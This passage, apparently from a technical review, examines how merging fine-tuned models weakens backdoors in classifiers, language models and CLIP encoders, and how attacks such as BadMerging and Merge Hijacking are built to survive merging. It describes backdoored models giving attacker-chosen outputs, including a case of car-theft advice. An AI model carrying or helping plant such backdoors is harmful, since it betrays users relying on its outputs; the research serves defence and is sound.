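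How long the backdoored model was trained can also matter. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine epochs and averaged them in pairs. The worst pair, a nine-epoch backdoored model with a three-epoch clean one, had an ASR of 67.3%, well above the other pairs. This fits the margin account, in which a harder-trained backdoor takes more partners to dilute. They also tested 200 six-model merges, drawn at random from the 729 possible mixtures of training lengths, and the ASR stayed near the floor. Their conclusion that training length makes no difference therefore holds for merges of six models but not of two. An attacker can choose to train for longer, and a user with only one partner model cannot detect this.

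Lower poisoning rates made little difference to the results of merging. With 1% of the data poisoned, the rare-word backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered inputs before merging. After a six-model merge, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 12.7% and 13.7% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 20%. The ASR for LWS after merging rose slightly with the poisoning rate, from 26.8% to 32.0%. Larger base models behaved much like BERT. The rare-word ASR on SST-2 after merging was 8.1% for RoBERTa-large, 7.0% for Llama 2 7B and 5.0% for Mistral 7B.

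The merging rule made little difference when six models were merged. Averaged over the five attacks on SST-2, the ASR was 23.1% with the plain mean, 22.8% with TIES and 23.5% with Fisher merging. The rule matters more with two parents. When Li and colleagues merged a rare-word model with a clean one, the ASR was 39.3% with the plain mean and 69.2% with TIES, probably because TIES leaves parents with small changes out of its average. If the backdoored model changed a weight a lot and the clean one barely changed it, the merge keeps the whole change instead of half. TIES was also worse than the mean in the experiments with IMDB, Yelp and Amazon partners, so a user with few partners, or partners from other datasets, has good reason to prefer the mean.

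### Weaker results and rival defences

Arora and colleagues compared the six-model mean with four established defences. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) uses suspected poisoned examples to make the model unlearn the backdoor. Z-Defense deletes training examples containing phrases that appear suspiciously often with one label. ONION removes input words that a second language model flags as out of place. DAN uses the classifier's internal features to filter out inputs that seem to carry a trigger. The table gives the ASR averaged over the five attacks.

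| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Z-Defense | ONION | DAN | Six-model mean | Clean-model floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 54.5% | 39.6% | 81.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57.1% | 88.8% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 51.1% | 40.8% | 57.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 39.2% | 35.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Merging came first on SST-2 and AG News, and DAN came first on OLID and QNLI. DAN can get below the floor because it discards suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. This comparison also gave DAN the exact number of poisoned test inputs, which, as the paper points out, nobody running a classifier would know.

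The rival defenses' results varied widely, which the averages don't show. ABL eliminated the rare-word backdoor on SST-2 but left the Syntactic one at 92.6%. Z-Defense worked well against inserted words and sentences but left LWS at 94% or more on all four datasets. Even DAN left BITE at 79.9% on SST-2. Merging's highest figure across all 20 combinations was 64.3%, for the Syntactic attack on OLID, where the floor was 58.3%. Merging never failed completely, which may matter more than a slightly better average to someone who doesn't know which attack to expect.

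On OLID, the merged models still gave the attacker's answer for half of the triggered tweets. Most of that rate is the floor, because even a clean classifier labels a third of offensive tweets "not offensive" after a few rare strings are added, and 58% after the Syntactic attack rephrases them. The effect left was 15% on OLID, 13% on QNLI, 6% on SST-2 and under 1% on AG News. QNLI is therefore nearly as weak a result as OLID, though its raw ASR is only half as high. On QNLI, LWS ended 17.5 points above its floor, a larger gap than for any attack on OLID.

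OLID and QNLI also had by far the smallest training sets, with about 12,000 and 10,000 examples, compared with 67,000 for SST-2 and 108,000 for AG News. Models that have learned the task less thoroughly may favor the correct label too weakly to override even a diluted backdoor. Other differences between the datasets could explain the result just as well.

### Language models that follow instructions

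Language models trained to follow instructions can also be backdoored, though they write free text instead of picking from a short list of labels as a classifier does. Arora and colleagues tried three such attacks, merging the backdoored model with a clean one each time.

One attack poisons some of the tasks in the training set so that a trigger phrase makes the model judge any text positive. The repair reduced its attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for a clean model. Another test used models downloaded from a 2023 competition on detecting backdoors, whose trigger phrases make the model write a particular harmful string. The ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the result was the same for three different methods of choosing the next word. The last attack makes the model mention McDonald's in its answers. It was weak even before the repair, which reduced the share of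 answers containing the name from 3.4% to 0.2%.

The backdoored competition model scored 45.3% on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 57.0% for the clean one. Merging raised the score to 53.0%, so it restored some of the model's ordinary ability as well as weakening the backdoor. The backdoored model's low score also means that this backdoor was less well hidden than the ones in the classifiers.

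In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained their own clean model for the merge. They used LoRA to fine-tune the base model on a small set of clean examples, up to a tenth of the original training set, then averaged the result with the suspect model. Their full method also adds contrary evidence to the prompt, but merging accounted for most of the effect. On a dataset of short texts, each labeled with one of six emotions, merging alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack with several triggers from 100% to 12.5% in Llama 2 7B.

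The same paper reports a merge that kept its backdoor. Chen and colleagues wanted to know why their repair removes one ability and leaves another, since merging normally combines the abilities of its parents. They compared three merges on the emotion dataset:

- In their usual repair, the suspect model had learned the task from all the clean examples and a backdoor from a tenth of the poisoned ones. Its ASR was 72%. The partner had seen a tenth of the clean examples and had an ASR of 6%. The merged model's ASR was 8% and its clean accuracy 92%.
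- They then merged a model fine-tuned on clean data with a model fine-tuned on backdoor data. This time the ASR was 83%, again with a clean accuracy of 92%.
- Finally they reversed the roles of the clean and poisoned examples in the usual repair. The merged model obeyed the trigger every time and had a clean accuracy of 0%.

The outcome depends on what the two parent models had in common. In the usual repair, both parents could recognise emotions and only one had the backdoor. In the merge that kept the backdoor, one parent had only the skill and the other had only the backdoor, so both entered the average at half strength, and both survived. Halving the skill also halved the evidence for the correct answer that normally counteracts the backdoor. The backdoor was probably stronger to begin with, too, because the one in the usual repair worked only 72% of the time before merging. Chen and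 colleagues changed both factors at once, so their figures cannot show how much each contributed. In the reversed merge, both parents had the backdoor and only one had the skill, and the skill disappeared.

The usual repair is the better guide for a downloaded checkpoint, because an attacker has to upload a model that does its advertised job. A model that had learned only the trigger would fail the first ordinary test. The second merge more closely resembles combining a suspect model with models for unrelated tasks, which add little evidence for the correct answer, as in the CLIP tests.

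*Lethe* (2025) develops this approach and tests it on newer models. It uses SLERP by default and trains the clean partner on 10% of the data. On the emotion dataset, merging alone reduced the ASR of the same multi-trigger attack from 100% to 12.9% in Llama 2 and to 1.8% in a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. On SST-2, the paper tests five attacks on each of three language models, and merging alone left the ASR at or below 9.1% in all 15 combinations. Several of these attacks edit the weights directly, so the repair is not limited to data poisoning. However, some of the edits were crude, and one reduced GPT2-XL's clean accuracy to 57.9% on a two-way choice, low enough for any buyer to notice.

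These results are much better than the 59.3% and 39.3% that single clean partners achieved against rare words in BERT and RoBERTa. The base models, attacks and merging rules all differ, so it is hard to say why. The user also needs clean labelled examples, which someone with only the weights lacks. *Lethe* agrees with the earlier work on TIES. When the prompt also included dictionary definitions of key words, TIES left an ASR of 36.5% on one chat attack, compared with 10.5% for the plain mean. The mean and SLERP tied for the best overall score.

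### Backdoors that a low attack success rate can miss

In a two-way classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) counts every error on triggered inputs, because an input that does not get the attacker's label gets the correct one. An ASR of 12.7% on SST-2 means the merged model classified the other 87.3% of triggered sentences correctly. AG News has four labels, so a trigger could also push an item into a wrong category that the attacker did not choose, and the ASR would not count that error.

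The attack success rate (ASR) can overstate a repair far more easily for free text than for class labels. If a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered request with one fixed refusal, the repaired model may refuse in slightly different words or produce nonsense. Both outcomes lower an ASR based on exact matching and so count as a successful repair, although the user still gets no help. Longer target strings make this worse because one changed word breaks the match. If a string is 20 words long and the merged model has an 80% chance of getting each word right, the whole string appears only about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}\approx 0.01$). A person reading the output would still recognize the backdoor's effect in most of the answers.

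This objection applies to the fall from 98.5% to 2.0% in the competition models. Arora and colleagues counted outputs containing the target string and tested general ability on ordinary questions without a trigger, but they did not report what the merged model wrote in the other 98% of cases. Their result for the positive-judgement attack is more secure, because the attacker there wants a simple verdict and the rate fell almost to that of the clean model.

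Some researchers judge the meaning of an answer instead of its wording. *Lethe* uses another language model to decide whether a reply is harmful. In one of its examples, the backdoored DeepSeek-R1 model was asked which car is easiest to steal and named a small, older car of low value. After merging, it gave a list that began with classic cars, and it refused only when the prompt also contained definitions of "car" and "steal". An exact-match test based on the first answer would have passed the merged model, even though its new answer would still help a thief.

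Even a judge that assesses the meaning of answers needs a baseline, because a model with no backdoor might also answer some harmful questions. A fuller test would give the merged model and a clean model the same requests, with and without the trigger, and count the good answers in each case. If the merged model has recovered, the trigger should change its answers no more than it changes the clean model's. This test would also reveal a repair that suppressed the backdoor by making the model worse at everything.

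For a classifier, an attack success rate (ASR) describes a trigger at only one strength. A six-way mean still contains a sixth of the backdoor vector, and the trigger may still shift the classifier's scores towards the target class without often changing its prediction. Arora and colleagues inserted one, three or five rare strings and reported a single ASR for all of them. If each extra string strengthens the effect, an attacker who suspects a repair could insert more. Testers could measure the remaining weakness by adding strings until the attack works again, then comparing the result with the same test on a clean model, since enough nonsense words would presumably confuse that too.

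## When the merged models share a backdoor

A six-way mean keeps only a sixth of the backdoor vector if a single parent supplied it. Call a parent with the backdoor a carrier, and suppose that $k$ of the $n$ parents carry the same backdoor vector $b$. The mean is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+\frac{k}{n}\,b$$

so another partner helps only if it lowers the share of carriers. Arora and colleagues set this case aside when they proposed the repair. They allowed compromised partners, but only ones "backdoored by other patterns", which is the favourable case.

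Separately trained models will rarely have identical backdoor vectors, even if they learned the same trigger. If the $k$ vectors are equally long and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, the merge contains any one of them at an effective coefficient of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{n}$$

This is $1/n$ for unrelated vectors and $k/n$ for identical ones. The table gives the values for six parents. The bracketed margins use the earlier invented example, $m(\lambda)=-4+10\lambda$, in which the backdoor works once the coefficient passes 0.4.

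| Carriers among six parents | Unrelated vectors | Similarity of 0.5 | Identical vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 (−2.3) | 0.17 (−2.3) | 0.17 (−2.3) |
| Three | 0.17 (−2.3) | 0.33 (−0.7) | 0.50 (+1.0) |
| Six | 0.17 (−2.3) | 0.58 (+1.8) | 1.00 (+6.0) |

In this example, the repair fails with three identical carriers, and with six the merged model is as badly backdoored as the original download. With three half-similar carriers, the merge falls just short of the point where the repair fails. Linear predictions are also least reliable with three carriers, because Zhu and colleagues' error bound is largest when half the parents are carriers.

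Merging more models helps only if few of them carry the backdoor. Suppose a fifth of the available siblings share the suspect model's backdoor and the user picks partners at random. With five partners, backdoored models make up more than 40% of the merge about 26% of the time. With 19 partners, this happens about 2% of the time. If half the available siblings have the backdoor, the figures are 81% and 82%.

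A fixed merging coefficient makes the problem worse because each parent that carries the backdoor adds to it. At the usual 0.3 per parent, two identical carriers contribute 0.6 of a backdoor vector and four contribute 1.2, more than any of them had before merging. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a paper on attacking merged language models, provides some evidence that the malicious model's share of the merge also matters for text. Its experiment merged three models, varied the malicious one's share and split the rest equally between the other two. When that share was low, the attack success rate (ASR) was low on all three tasks.

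### How much separately trained backdoors overlap

Pawlak and colleagues combined two backdoor vectors at varying strengths in a CLIP model and measured the first trigger's attack success rate (ASR). Adding the second vector raised the ASR strongly when the two attacks differed only in random seed or patch position. The increase was smaller when the attacks had different target classes or came from models trained for different tasks. Two people who train on the same poisoned data may therefore produce backdoors that reinforce each other, even if they have nothing else in common.

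The effect was not symmetrical. The vector for a small patch strengthened an attack with a larger patch more than the larger patch's vector strengthened an attack with the small one. A fixed patch's vector also strengthened an attack with an optimised trigger, but not the other way round. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so the formula above can only be a rough guide.

Pawlak and colleagues also report that the cosine similarity between backdoor vectors was 0.39 to 0.47 for fixed patches and 0.60 to 0.72 for inherent triggers, which exploit a weakness in the base model. If three of six parents carry the backdoor, the formula gives effective coefficients of about 0.30 to 0.32 for fixed patches and 0.37 to 0.41 for inherent triggers.

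The lower similarity figures may not reflect a shared backdoor. If two backdoor vectors were computed by subtracting the same clean model, both contain the quirks of that model's training run, with a minus sign. This alone produces a similarity of 0.5 when the quirks of separate runs are unrelated and equally large. The fixed-patch figures are below 0.5, so they are evidence of overlap only if each vector was computed with its own clean model. The transfer experiment is better evidence because it measured the models' behavior.

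Two carriers can also share a trigger but have different targets. Each target then gets about $1/n$ of its original support, and the two compete on every triggered input. Any effect the backdoors share, such as lowering the correct label's score, still adds up, so the merged model could misclassify most triggered inputs while the ASR for each target stayed low. To detect this, a tester would also have to measure accuracy on triggered inputs.

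In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of backdoored diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The models in each pair had different targets. When triggered, one produced a particular picture of a hat and the other a picture of a cat. With three ordinary attacks, neither picture appeared in more than 0.2% of the merged models' triggered outputs. With an attack built to survive merging, the cat never appeared, but the hat appeared every time in models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and 48% of the time in models trained on celebrity faces.

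The face models are the more informative pair because their hat backdoor had an ASR of zero after merging with a clean partner. A partner with a different target therefore seems to have strengthened the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 models, the merge also ruined ordinary images, and any user would have noticed. Their score for distance from real photographs was about 434, compared with 46 to 50 for the other attacks.

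### The closest test of several carriers

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) took six CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different image task, backdoored two or four of them, and merged all six. They used TrojViT, an attack designed for this type of image encoder. The table gives the ASR on each task under the plain mean.

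| Task | Carrier in which merges | Clean model alone | Backdoored model alone | Two carriers | Four carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | both | 24.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | both | 42.1% | 98.4% | 86.2% | 80.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | four-carrier only | 20.8% | 98.6% | 36.1% | 68.2% |
| Stanford Cars | four-carrier only | 2.4% | 99.6% | 1.4% | 53.8% |
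| SVHN (house numbers) | neither | 36.2% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 89.1% |
| DTD (textures) | neither | 22.8% | 98.9% | 26.1% | 22.0% |

The model trained on house numbers was always clean, yet when it was merged with four backdoored models, the trigger worked on house numbers about as often as if that model had a backdoor too. Yang and colleagues call this backdoor transfer and suggest that the backdoors are in weights that all the tasks use. The textures model came from the same base but showed no such effect.

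Part of the rise in ASR on house numbers comes from lost accuracy. Averaging six unrelated tasks cut accuracy there from 96% to between 66% and 68%, which left weaker evidence for the correct digit. Layer-wise AdaMerging kept accuracy above 92%, and its ASR with two carriers was 38.2%, only two points above the clean model's. With four carriers its ASR was 54.3%, so lost accuracy does not explain the whole rise. One of the added carriers had learned handwritten digits, the task closest to house numbers.

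These backdoors survived far better than the fixed patch in the earlier six-task merges, which fell to 5%. Their triggers were larger, with six to nine patches covering up to about 5% of the image instead of 1%, and had high floors on several tasks. The experiment does not test the $k/n$ rule directly, because the carriers had learned different tasks and so their backdoor vectors were not identical.

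The merging rule also affected ASR, which with four carriers averaged 75.5% on the four backdoored tasks under the plain mean and 92.4% under TIES. If carriers change a weight in the same direction, that can determine which direction TIES keeps. TIES also leaves parents that barely changed the weight out of its average, so the shared change may keep its full size.

Adding a clean model for the same task as each backdoored one still helped. Under direct averaging, the average ASR over the six tasks fell from 53.8% to 29.5% with two backdoored models and from 68.9% to 33.6% with four. With six clean models, it was 24.8%.

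No published work on merging appears to have planted the same trigger and target in several same-task siblings and measured the ASR as the number of carriers rises. The experiment would need only six siblings, one patch, one target class and a merge for each number of carriers from zero to six. For now, the $k/n$ rule rests on the algebra and on the transfer results from CLIP.

### A backdoor in the base model

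If the base model itself carries the backdoor, every checkpoint fine-tuned from it starts with all of $b$. Fine-tuning may erode some of this. If parent $i$ keeps a fraction $r_i$, the coefficient in the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

Should each parent keep 90% of the backdoor, a merge of six keeps 90%, and so does a merge of sixty.

Attackers can make these fractions high, as Kurita and colleagues did with RIPPLEs, their attack on BERT. A more recent example is *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which backdoored E5, an embedding model for search. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 epochs left a large gap between the model's performance on clean and triggered queries. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights before fine-tuning did not close the gap.

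Arora and colleagues tested their repair against RIPPLEs. They poisoned BERT-Base using Amazon, IMDB or Yelp reviews, fine-tuned the result on clean SST-2 data, and merged it with their other backdoored SST-2 models. They report that the merge neutralised the attack.

The partner models in this test almost certainly did not share the poisoned base. The paper's standard procedure fine-tunes models from ordinary BERT-Base, so the poisoned weights probably entered the merge only through the RIPPLEs model and were diluted like any other backdoor carried by a minority of the models. The test is therefore weak evidence that merging would protect a user who downloads a poisoned base model, fine-tunes it several times and averages the results.

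The backdoors in the merged models may still have overlapped. One of the partner models had learned the rare-word attack, and Arora and colleagues took the trigger words for that attack from Kurita and colleagues. If the RIPPLEs model responded to the same words with the same target, then at least two of the merged models shared a backdoor and averaging still worked.

The experiment suggests merging checkpoints fine-tuned from the poisoned copy with checkpoints fine-tuned from the developer's own release. The two remain compatible when the attacker has only lightly modified a public base model, because its units stay in their original order and its weights change little. The checkpoints from the developer's release do not contain the backdoor unless that release is itself poisoned, in which case the remedy fails.

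### Why inherent triggers work when every parent is clean

An inherent trigger exploits a weakness in $\theta_0$, which every merge keeps without scaling it down. Siblings differ from the base model only by their task vectors, so a patch that an attacker optimised against the base model may work on them too.

As a control in *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues optimised a patch against the original CLIP and merged six models, none of which had a planted backdoor. Across five merging rules and two datasets, the patch had an attack success rate of 11% to 52%, while the rate for an unoptimised patch never exceeded 0.4%.

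Merging had made the CIFAR-100 model more vulnerable to the same patch, which worked on only 0.45% of images before the merge, but on 18.2% after task arithmetic and 52.3% after TIES. Fine-tuning for CIFAR-100 had apparently almost removed the weakness, and merging that model with five unrelated ones brought it back. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high figure for TIES to its keeping the merged weights closer to the base model, where the patch is most effective.

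Same-task siblings offer some protection because their mean keeps the shared change $s$ in full and so stays further from the base model. When Pawlak and colleagues merged only clean models, the inherent trigger weakened as they added siblings trained on the same task, but not as they added models for other tasks. A fixed patch had no effect in either case because none of the clean models had learned to respond to it.

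An attacker who relies on an inherent trigger does not need to upload anything. Attackers can also train a backdoor on top of an inherent trigger, and the strongest attacks on merging use this method.

### How parents come to share a backdoor

The most obvious way for merged models to share a backdoor is to inherit it from a common base model, which need not be the well-known model that the whole family derives from. People often fine-tune a checkpoint that somebody else has already fine-tuned. If that intermediate checkpoint has a backdoor, every model derived from it may inherit the backdoor, while other models in the family stay clean.

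A poisoned public dataset can also give otherwise unlinked models the same backdoor. Every model trained on the data learns the same trigger and target. The training runs differ mainly in random seed and settings, and Pawlak and colleagues found strong transfer across this kind of difference. Merge partners trained on the suspect model's dataset make the best repair if they are clean, but they are also the most likely to have the same backdoor.

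Merged models can also share a backdoor because they are copies of the same backdoored model. Yang and colleagues describe how users download models, fine-tune them and upload them again. An attacker could also publish several versions of one backdoored model under different names. Even careful researchers can end up merging related models. Of the eight sentiment classifiers that Arora and colleagues took from the Hub, two came from one uploader and had nearly identical names. There is no sign that either was backdoored, and only one of the 28 pairs they tested contained both.

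Merged models on the Hub can also include a backdoored model that the user doesn't know about. Suppose a user averages a suspect checkpoint with two public merges, each of which gives that checkpoint a weight of one half. The backdoor's coefficient is then $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)/3$, or two thirds, rather than the one third the user expects.

Finally, several models may have been trained on the outputs of one teacher model. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to show that this training can transmit a triggered behaviour even when the outputs look harmless. The student in their experiment was a fresh copy of the teacher's own model, so the experiment doesn't show how often unrelated students of one teacher would end up with the same backdoor.

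### Checking whether partners are independent

Lineage records can show that two checkpoints are related, but not that they are independent. Tests on the weights are harder to fake than uploaders' records, but they usually show that two models have a common ancestor, which is already true of any siblings a user could merge. The user needs to know whether the models share anything more recent than the base model. Two models that learned from the same poisoned dataset have no ancestor more recent than the base, so no lineage test would reveal that they share the data.

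Task-vector similarity can reveal near-copies. A lightly retrained copy of a checkpoint should have almost the same task vector as the original, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Pawlak and colleagues found average similarities of only 0.54 to 0.56 between models fine-tuned separately on the same data, so a pair at 0.95 is suspicious.

Similarity is much less use for finding a shared backdoor between models that are otherwise separate. Take two siblings with a clean similarity of 0.56 and give both the same backdoor vector, unrelated to their clean task vectors and 0.3 times as long. Their similarity becomes

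$$\frac{0.56+0.3^2}{1+0.3^2}\approx 0.60$$

Ordinary differences in data or learning rate could easily produce a change of 0.04. And if the backdoor is in the base model, the task vectors do not contain it, because subtracting the base model's weights removes it.

The base model therefore needs its own check. *DiffSafeMerge* assumes that whoever does the merging keeps a trusted copy of the base model, obtained independently of the uploaders. A user can come close to this by downloading the base model from its developer and computing task vectors against that copy. A backdoor added to an intermediate checkpoint then appears in the task vectors of all its descendants, and may make them similar enough to expose them. This method would still miss poison in the developer's own release or an inherent weakness.

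For the rest, the user has to rely on choosing partners that come from different uploaders, were trained on different data and are not merges of unknown content. If each partner was trained on a different dataset, one poisoned dataset can have reached only one of them. But different data also makes each partner less effective, as the tests with IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews showed, so the user needs several.

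## Backdoors designed to survive merging, and stronger repairs

A plain mean repairs a backdoored checkpoint only if the backdoor fails at a fraction of its full strength. An attacker who expects the model to be merged can design a backdoor that violates this condition. In the margin example, with −4 for clean models and +6 for the backdoored one, the backdoor failed below a coefficient of 0.4. Suppose the attacker finds a trigger for which the clean margin is only −0.5, and trains the backdoor until the margin reaches +9.5. The crossing point drops to 0.05, so the user needs more than 20 parents instead of three. If the trigger gives even clean models a positive margin, the merged margin will stay positive however many clean siblings are added.

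Attackers can look for such triggers in the base model, because every model fine-tuned from it inherits its weaknesses to some degree. Zhang and colleagues did this in BadMerging, which they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for merging. The attacker supplied one of the six CLIP models being merged. Across five merging rules, the ASR was between 96.7% and 99.5% when the attacker's task was CIFAR-100, and at least 99.8% when it was ImageNet100. No older attack exceeded 29% in the same merges. Under task arithmetic, average accuracy over the six tasks was 76.4% with the attacker's CIFAR-100 model and 76.5% with a clean one, so ordinary use would not reveal the attack.

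Neither part of the design was enough on its own. The optimised patch without a planted backdoor worked on 11% to 52% of images. A backdoor trained to tolerate small coefficients but used with an ordinary patch worked on at most 22%.

BadMerging could also compromise tasks for which the attacker supplied no model. In one test, the attacker supplied only the CIFAR-100 model, and someone else supplied a clean traffic-sign model. The merged model classified 93% to 99% of triggered traffic signs as "stop sign". When the target was a particular model of car, the attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time.

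In merges that used task arithmetic at its fixed coefficient of 0.3, adding models lowered the ASR on the attacker's own task only a little, from 100% with two tasks to 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. The fixed coefficient kept the attacker's share the same as models were added. A plain mean would shrink that share, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work.

### Designed attacks against a plain mean

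Pawlak and colleagues ran the more relevant experiment, merging one backdoored model with clean models trained on the same task. They also strengthened each attack by combining several backdoor vectors into one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). Merges of ten models used a coefficient of 0.1 per model, and merges of six used 0.2.

| Merge | Attacker's dataset | Fixed patch | Fixed patch, strengthened | BadMerging | BadMerging, strengthened |
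|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parents, same task | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 27.3% | 97.2% |
| Ten parents, same task | ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 29.5% | 84.0% | 99.99% |
| Six parents, same task | CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 100% | 34.9% | 100% |
| Six parents, same task | ImageNet100 | 0.4% | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Six parents, different tasks | CIFAR-100 | 2.0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Six parents, different tasks | ImageNet100 | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

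On CIFAR-100, BadMerging's attack success rate was 35% when the backdoored model was merged with models for the same task, and 99.9% when it was merged with models for other tasks. On ImageNet100, using same-task models made almost no difference until ten models were merged, and even with ten the attack worked five times in six.

The strengthened fixed patch, which does not exploit the base model, survived every merge of six models. In merges of ten at half the coefficient, its success rate fell to 12% and 29%. Dilution therefore still works against this kind of trigger, but a defender has to find more sibling models to merge. Merging ten models had almost no effect on the strengthened version of BadMerging.

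Results vary widely around these averages. BadMerging's 27.3% on CIFAR-100, for example, has a standard deviation of 12 points. Results also depend on the image encoder. With a larger one, ViT-L/14, the original BadMerging fell below 0.3% on both datasets after a ten-way merge, while the strengthened form kept 32% on CIFAR-100 and 94% on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder splits images into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which are too small to contain the 22-by-22 trigger. With ConvNeXt, the original attack reached 11% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on ImageNet100, and the strengthened one reached about 100% on both.

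Changing the merging rule is not a reliable repair either. In the same ten-way merges, TIES left BadMerging at 58% on CIFAR-100, twice the figure for the mean, and at 67% on ImageNet100, somewhat below the mean's figure for that dataset.

Language models are vulnerable to this kind of attack too. *Merge Hijacking* reports a backdoor that survived merging across several language models, merging rules and tasks, including merges with models published by others, while the merged models kept their ordinary abilities. The backdoor also survived rewording of the prompt, a filter applied during generation, and pruning followed by fine-tuning. It does depend on the malicious model's share of the merge, as described earlier, which is the only sign that adding more clean models might help.

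Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Purity to Peril* that merging parent models that each pass inspection can still produce a backdoored model, so the user has to test the merged model as well as its parents.

### Subtracting a stand-in backdoor

Backdoor vectors from different attacks overlap, which is bad for a user who merges several carriers. It also gives a defender something to subtract. Pawlak and colleagues propose that the defender fine-tune two models on any labelled image dataset, one clean and one with a simple backdoor of the defender's own, such as a white square. The difference between them is a stand-in backdoor vector $u$, which the defender removes from the merge:

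$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{merged}}-\mu u$$

The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger, target or data. The main extra work is the two training runs, though the defender could presumably reuse $u$ on later merges from the same base model.

At $\mu=0.3$, subtraction using a white square lowered BadMerging's ASR on ImageNet100 from 84.0% to 66.8%, and using another fixed pattern lowered it to 65.3%. On CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 27.3% to 20.7% and 16.6%, respectively. Accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point. The subtraction did not help against the strengthened attack on ImageNet100, where at least 99.8% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. On CIFAR-100, 89% still did with the better of the two patterns.

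A stronger subtraction, at $\mu=0.5$, reduced the original BadMerging's success rate to 51% on ImageNet100 and 11% on CIFAR-100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. It also had more effect on some other encoders. With ViT-L/14, it cut the strengthened attack's success rate from 32% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 94% to 57% on ImageNet100.

A ten-way mean includes the attacker's vector at a coefficient of only 0.1, while the defender subtracts the stand-in at 0.3, three times that weight. Much of the attack still remained, which suggests that the two vectors only partly overlap. Some of BadMerging's success also comes from the base model's weakness, which the subtraction may not remove.

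Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a merge of six tasks and chose a much larger strength, $\mu=2$. BadMerging's ASR fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%, so at that strength the method evidently removes a good deal of useful skill too. Preparing and applying the stand-in took 3.7 hours in their timing test. Pawlak and colleagues themselves call the method a simple baseline.

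### Masking part of each task vector

Yang and colleagues try to find the individual weights that carry the backdoor and return them to their base-model values. They call the method Defense-Aware Merging. It assumes that the base model is clean, and it needs unlabelled images from every task in the merge. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Merge the models and adjust the merging coefficients until the merged model is as confident as possible on the unlabelled images.
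2. For each task, search for one disturbance that can be added to any image and that imitates the effect of a trigger. The search relies on earlier findings that disturbances which fool a backdoored model tend to produce features like those of triggered images.
3. Adjust a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, so that the model is confident on both the plain and the disturbed images.
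4. Apply the mask to every task vector and merge again.

The merged weights are then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\frac{m\odot\tau_i}{\bar m}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors weight by weight and $\bar m$ is the mask's expected value, which compensates for the weights it shrinks. The paper describes two masks, one for conflicts between tasks and one for backdoors, but the implementation uses a single mask for both.

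Yang and colleagues tested the method on the TrojViT merges described earlier. With two carriers, the ASR averaged over the two backdoored tasks was 93.1% under the plain mean. It fell to 73.2% with AdaMerging (which learns coefficients for each layer), 70.8% with the best earlier merging method, and 64.5% with the new mask. With four carriers, the ASR was 75.5% under the plain mean, 41.6% with AdaMerging, and 34.0% with the mask. Most of the improvement over the mean therefore came from learning the coefficients, which AdaMerging already did. Average accuracy was less than a point lower with the mask than with the best earlier merging method, and the whole procedure took 35 minutes on one V100 graphics card.

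The results differed greatly between tasks. In the two-carrier merge, the ASR on aerial scenes ended at 43.4%, close to the clean model's 42.1%. On satellite images it was still 85.6%, compared with 24.4% for a clean model. One possible reason is that the images have no labels, so the training rewards confidence and cannot check correctness. A model that confidently gives the attacker's label to every disturbed image therefore scores well.

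Masking worked best when the merge also included clean models for the same tasks as the carriers. When Yang and colleagues added one such model per carrier, the average ASR over all six tasks was 24.5% with two carriers, which reached the clean-model floor, and 27.1% with four. Directly averaging the same models gave ASRs about five and six points higher, respectively.

They also added BadMerging to their original merges, and the average ASR over the six tasks rose by about one point at most. Even if the whole rise came from one task, ASR on that task would have risen by only about six points, far from the near-total success that Zhang and colleagues measured. This is encouraging, but it rests on two averages, without a breakdown for the task under attack.

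### Training an extra parent to counter the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues presented a more effective repair at ICML 2026. Linear Feature Path Minimization takes a merged model that may be backdoored and trains one more parent for it to cancel the effect of triggers. The defender needs a trusted base model, as in *DiffSafeMerge*, and a set of labelled images, which don't have to come from the tasks in the merge. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet.

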